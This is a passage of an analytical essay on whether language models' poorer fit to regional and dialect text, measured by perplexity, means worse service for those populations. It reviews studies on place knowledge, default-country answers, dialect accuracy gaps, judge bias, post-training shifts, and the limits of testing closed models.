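4. A model that predicts a population's text worse represents that population worse.
5. A population that a model represents worse will get worse service from it.

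If all five are true, people in India, Malaysia and the Philippines can expect worse service than Americans from products built on these models.

The safest claim is that the models predict some samples better than others. American and Indian tweets are about two standard deviations apart under both model families, and *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* found a gap in the same direction in other texts. The evidence is much weaker for countries in the middle of the table, whose order depends on the model.

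We can reasonably expect a model to predict the samples equally well only if they have about the same inherent entropy. Dunn and colleagues can reply that they built the samples to be comparable for this reason, but 250 shared keywords can't guarantee similar entropy.

Leftover differences in topic may be too small to explain the gap, but the standardised scores don't show how large the gap is. If one standard deviation were about 0.05 nats per token, the gap between the United States and India would be roughly 0.11 nats, and a modest difference in subject matter might explain it. If one standard deviation were 0.3 nats, the Indian tweets would have nearly twice the perplexity of the American ones, and topic would be an unlikely explanation.

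A better defence gives up comparability. What people in Lahore tweet about is part of how they write, so a model that can't predict their complaints about smog fits them worse, whatever the reason. This defends a claim about fit. But the gap could then come from Lahore's news and street names as much as from its English, so it would no longer show that the models are poor models of English.

Whether a better fit means better representation depends on what "represent" means. Dunn and colleagues call their test "a direct view of the representativeness of the models". If representing a population just means predicting its text, the fourth claim is true by definition, but any conclusion about service needs further evidence. If "represent" means something more, worse service follows more naturally, but low perplexity is no longer enough to show good representation. The argument seems to work without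 further evidence only if it switches between these two meanings.

### Five senses of "represents"

| Sense | A direct test | What perplexity shows |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts the group's text | Score a sample of that text | Exactly this |
| Can write in its variety | Ask speakers to judge text the model writes | Something for base models, less for assistants |
| Knows its places and facts | Ask questions with known answers | A little, since unfamiliar names raise the score |
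| Reflects its opinions | Compare the model's answers with a survey of the group | Almost nothing |
| Works equally well for it | Compare results on tasks its members need done | Uncertain |

A base model generates text from the same probabilities that determine its perplexity, so if those probabilities closely matched tweets from Lagos, the model's own tweets would read like them. Poor fit is weaker evidence that a model can't write in a language variety, because the model may give that variety low probability by default and still imitate it well when asked.

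Knowledge of places follows a different pattern from fit. Decoupes, Interdonato and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of geographical distortions in language models*, gave models the names of 4,913 cities with more than 100,000 people and asked which country each was in. They report that the models know Africa least well, but of the five generative models they tested, only Llama 2 did worst on Africa. GPT-3.5 got 81% of African cities right, 75% of North American ones and 71% of European ones. (Some of the American errors came from cities that share a name with a European one, such as Paris or Athens.)

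GPT-3.5 also got 84% of Asian cities right, although OPT and BLOOM fitted tweets from South and Southeast Asia worst. The comparison is loose because the models differ and the Asian figure includes China and Japan. Still, a model could easily identify Chennai as a city in India but predict its residents' tweets poorly.

A model can also write a language well but fail some of its speakers. *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that was asked in Spanish for the national emergency number and answered "911". That is correct in Mexico, but the number in Spain is 112.

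The LocQA benchmark consists of 44 such questions in 12 languages, with separate answers for 49 countries or regions. The questions never name a place, so the answers show which country's facts a model assumes by default. A model may know the right number for Spain and still not give it. Among English-speaking countries, the models favoured the United States and neglected South Africa, New Zealand and Australia.

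Within each language, the models favoured places with more speakers. This preference had a correlation of 0.64 with the logarithm of the number of speakers. The 2024 study found no clear relationship between population and fit, but it used countries' total populations, so the two results need not conflict.

### Whether fit predicts service

There is good reason to expect a model to serve a population poorly if it fits that population's language poorly. Language models acquire most of their abilities by learning to predict text, so a model that predicts a population's writing badly has probably learned less about that population. Magnusson and colleagues cite three studies as evidence that a model's loss may predict its performance on tasks. Dunn and colleagues cite work by Sidney Wong and others in which further training on text from particular populations improved the detection of homophobic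 and transphobic comments. This work shows that local text can help, but it doesn't show that perplexity would have identified the populations that needed help.

Comparisons between models are less encouraging. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* found that models' rankings on language modelling correlated poorly with their rankings on tasks. The largest OPT model had the best fit to the tweets grouped by race, but OpenAI's text-davinci-002 had the best accuracy across the benchmark's core tasks. Open models as a group trailed the others on all of those tasks. Post-training is probably part of the reason, since text-davinci-002 had been post-trained and OPT had not.

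Magnusson and colleagues found that task scores tended to rise with better fit to some of their text sources and fall with better fit to others. They warn against assuming that a better fit to a community's text means the model has gained the skills that community values.

These results don't refute the argument that a model works better for people whose language it fits better, because they compare different models, while the argument compares populations under a single model. A model could have mediocre overall fit and excellent task scores, yet still perform worst for the populations it fits worst. Testing this requires running the same tasks in more than one language variety.

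Yang ran such a test on 1,200 questions in mathematics, logic, programming and planning, each written in both standard English and African American English. These are the results for five of the eight models when they reasoned step by step.

| Model | Accuracy, standard English | Accuracy, African American English | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.1% | 88.0% | 3.1 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.1% | 79.6% | 1.5 |
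| Llama 3 70B | 73.7% | 69.3% | 4.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 66.7% | 65.1% | 1.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 55.9% | 50.2% | 5.7 |

All eight models were less accurate overall on the African American English versions, with or without step-by-step reasoning, and the average drop was 3.4 points. For a strong model, a drop of a few points can be a large relative increase in errors. GPT-5.5's error rate rose from 8.9% to 12.0%, so someone writing in African American English would get about a third more wrong answers.

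The models also had higher perplexity on the African American English versions, so fit and service were both worse for this variety. But perplexity was a bad guide to how much worse the service was. Dropping 15% of the letters from the standard questions raised perplexity more than switching to African American English did, so a developer who used perplexity to decide what to fix would have started with the missing letters. Yet in a test of nine smaller models, the African American English versions reduced accuracy by 3.1 points, while none of the damaged or machine-translated versions reduced it by more than 1.2.

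Yang's test of reading one character at a time also gives evidence on whether uncertainty about a question's wording carries over into the answer. Across 13,197 pairs, changes in the uncertainty gap between the two versions of a question had essentially no correlation (0.001) with changes in the same gap when the models answered. This counts against the simple idea that uncertainty about the wording carries over directly into the answer. It doesn't show that fit is irrelevant to accuracy, because the test used an artificial way of reading and measured uncertainty instead of perplexity.

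Fit could also affect service when language models act as judges. Developers use models to choose the better of two answers, both to evaluate other models and to train them. Earlier research found that these judges tend to favour answers with low perplexity, so they could mark people down for writing in an unfamiliar variety. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested whether this tendency explains why judges often prefer English answers to answers in other languages. They used exam questions professionally translated into 14 languages and told the judges to ignore the language of the answers.

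The correlation between a judge's preference and the difference in log-perplexity was about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity explained only about 9% to 16% of the variance in preference. For one judge, M-Prometheus-14B, an answer's language explained a good deal more when the language was Yoruba, but much less when it was Chinese.

Perplexity may play a larger role than these results suggest. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite each answer in the judge's own style before scoring it, which they acknowledge may have added noise. They also measured perplexity per token, which isn't comparable between languages that a tokeniser splits differently. Both problems would understate the effect of perplexity and overstate the effect of the language itself. The results also may not apply to varieties of English, since a judge that penalises Yoruba may not treat Nigerian English the same way.

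Poor service from a language model could do the most harm in an emergency. Decoupes and colleagues warn that language models often contain the least information about the regions most vulnerable to natural disasters, which could limit their use in humanitarian work. Their evidence on disaster tweets doesn't show this effect. It comes from an earlier project that trained four models to sort more than 77,000 English tweets from 19 disasters into categories such as damaged infrastructure and rescue efforts. Here are the models' average scores, out of 1.

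| Disaster | Average score for each event |
|---|---|
| Earthquakes | Italy 0.88, Ecuador 0.87, Mexico 0.85, Pakistan 0.83, New Zealand 0.76 |
| Floods | Sri Lanka 0.75, Maryland 0.75, Kerala 0.74, American Midwest 0.72 |
| Wildfires | Canada 0.78, Greece 0.77, California 0.76 |
| Storms | Hurricane Matthew 0.79, Cyclone Idai 0.79, Hurricanes Florence 0.77, Harvey 0.76, Irma 0.72, Maria 0.72 and Dorian 0.69 |

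The type of disaster mattered more than its location, as Decoupes and colleagues conclude. The models did about as well on floods in Sri Lanka and Kerala as on floods in the United States, and better on an earthquake in Pakistan than on one in New Zealand.

These scores don't prove that service is equal, because the researchers trained the models on tweets from the disasters themselves, which could have made up for a poor initial fit. The Ecuador tweets were also less detailed. About 85% of their place references named only the country, compared with about 15% for American hurricanes, where people also named streets and landmarks. Finding those places on a map is a harder task, and Decoupes and colleagues cite a study in which models did it more accurately for Western countries. That is some evidence of unequal service in locating places, but harm to disaster response is an inference, since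 nobody in this work measured it.

Poor fit is a reason to test how well a model serves a population, but not a substitute for testing. Language models fit African American English worse and are also less accurate on it. But speech recognisers made far more errors for Black speakers even though three language models predicted transcripts of their speech better. For most of the populations in the 2024 study, such as Malaysians and Filipinos, nobody has yet compared fit with results on matched tasks.

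### Whether the skew carries over to assistants

When developers turn a base model into an assistant, post-training could leave its skew alone, reduce it or add a new one.

Mor-Lan and colleagues gave their questions to base models from several families, including Gemma 3, Qwen and OLMo 3, and to versions trained to follow instructions. In every family, the instruction-trained models gave the American answer more often than the base models when asked in languages other than English. But they usually showed less preference between countries that share a language, such as Spain and Mexico.

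The likely reason is that instruction-trained models list more answers. An assistant asked in Korean for the international dialling code might give the codes for South Korea, the United States and Japan. The measure of American bias counts this as an American answer, even though the user also gets the right one. Across the models, increases in the number of answers correlated very strongly with increases in American bias (0.95). The correlation with more even treatment of other countries was weaker (0.47) and could be due to chance.

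Across the 32 models tested, including commercial ones, 17.5% of responses added an American answer to a correct local one, and 6.5% replaced the local answer with an American one. Replacing the local answer is clearly worse for the user, but a single score for American bias combines the two, so it may exaggerate how much harm instruction training does.

Post-training can also create preferences that a base model barely shows. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) compared seven base models with their chat versions. They described disputes between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's aircraft, and asked the models which country had acted more justifiably. They also swapped the countries' order and asked which had acted less justifiably, then kept the 31 scenarios in which models usually reversed their choice as they should.

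The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was close to neutral about China, but the chat version favoured China at odds of about 18 to 1. In six of the seven families, post-training moved the model's view of China in the direction expected from its developer's nationality. The exception was Yi, from the Chinese company 01.AI. Six out of seven could easily happen by chance, and only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China, so the evidence for a general pattern is much weaker than the evidence for a shift in Qwen.

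Bladon and Bent conclude that the bias comes from post-training. That seems likely for Qwen, but the base models were not all neutral. Bladon and Bent describe six of the seven as near-neutral, yet the one least favourable to China chose against it at odds of about 2 to 1. They also acknowledge that base models may have preferences that the study's questions don't reveal. All the models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the study can't establish which stage of post-training caused the changes.

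These findings show that a base model can be a bad guide to the assistant trained from it. Someone who studied only Qwen's base version would have missed Qwen's strongest national preference. But the findings are about opinions and default facts, so they don't show what happens to a model's fit to local English.

Reward models are another possible source of change. They score answers during post-training, and the assistant learns to produce answers that score highly. Yang gave ten of them the same questions and answers, with the questions in standard or African American English. Eight showed a statistically significant difference in average score between the two versions, but the direction varied. Pooled across the ten, scores were higher with the standard version for programming questions and with the African American English version for logic and planning. The effects were small, which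 makes it hard to predict whether training with these models would narrow or widen a gap.

Post-training can also improve service for everyone without making it equal. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, text-davinci-002 scored highest on both accuracy and fairness. The fairness score counted a model's worst result when the researchers altered a question, for example by changing its dialect. A high fairness score mostly requires high accuracy, so a model can achieve one and still perform worse on some language varieties than on others.

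A simple test would be to score the same tweets with a base model and its post-trained version. BLOOM and BLOOMZ would be a good pair because they share a tokeniser and Dunn and colleagues already have scores for BLOOM. If the countries kept the same order and the gaps in bits stayed the same, this kind of post-training would not have changed the skew in fit. Researchers would still need to test BLOOMZ on tasks from each population to find out how well it serves that population.

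### Closed models

Researchers can extend the method to closed models, which outsiders can use but not download, only if the provider returns the probability of each token in a text the user supplies. Dunn and colleagues didn't demonstrate the method on a closed model, and they name no provider that returns these probabilities.

Access of this kind can also disappear. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* relied on companies' interfaces for some of its models, and Magnusson and colleagues warn that such results may not remain reproducible. In 2026, Yang tested GPT-5.5's accuracy but calculated perplexity only for open models. Yang notes that outsiders can't check closed systems the same way without internal access.

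Many interfaces that do return probabilities give them only for the model's own output, and often only for the few most likely tokens. Zhou and colleagues, for example, collected the top five at each step of a judge's answer. A researcher could try to score a tweet by sending its opening words, checking the probability of the next token, and repeating with one more token each time. Scoring one sub-corpus of about 5,000 tokens from each of 900 places would take about 4.5 million requests.

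The missing probabilities would also bias the result. Suppose the next word is "matatu", with a probability of 1/1,024, and the least likely of the five listed tokens has a probability of 0.02. The researcher would know only that "matatu" has a probability of at most 0.02, so its surprise is at least 5.6 bits, when it is actually 10 bits. Using the lower limit would understate surprise most for text full of words to which the model gives low probabilities, so the worst-fitted populations would appear better fitted than they are.

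Chat interfaces add another problem because they usually treat the supplied words as a message to answer, so the next token starts a reply instead of continuing the tweet. Asking the assistant to continue the tweet doesn't solve this, because the score then depends partly on how well the assistant follows the instruction.

The companies that run closed models have the probabilities and could run the test themselves. Outsiders can more easily directly measure how well a model serves its users, since that requires only the model's answers, as in Yang's comparison of GPT-5.5's accuracy in two varieties.
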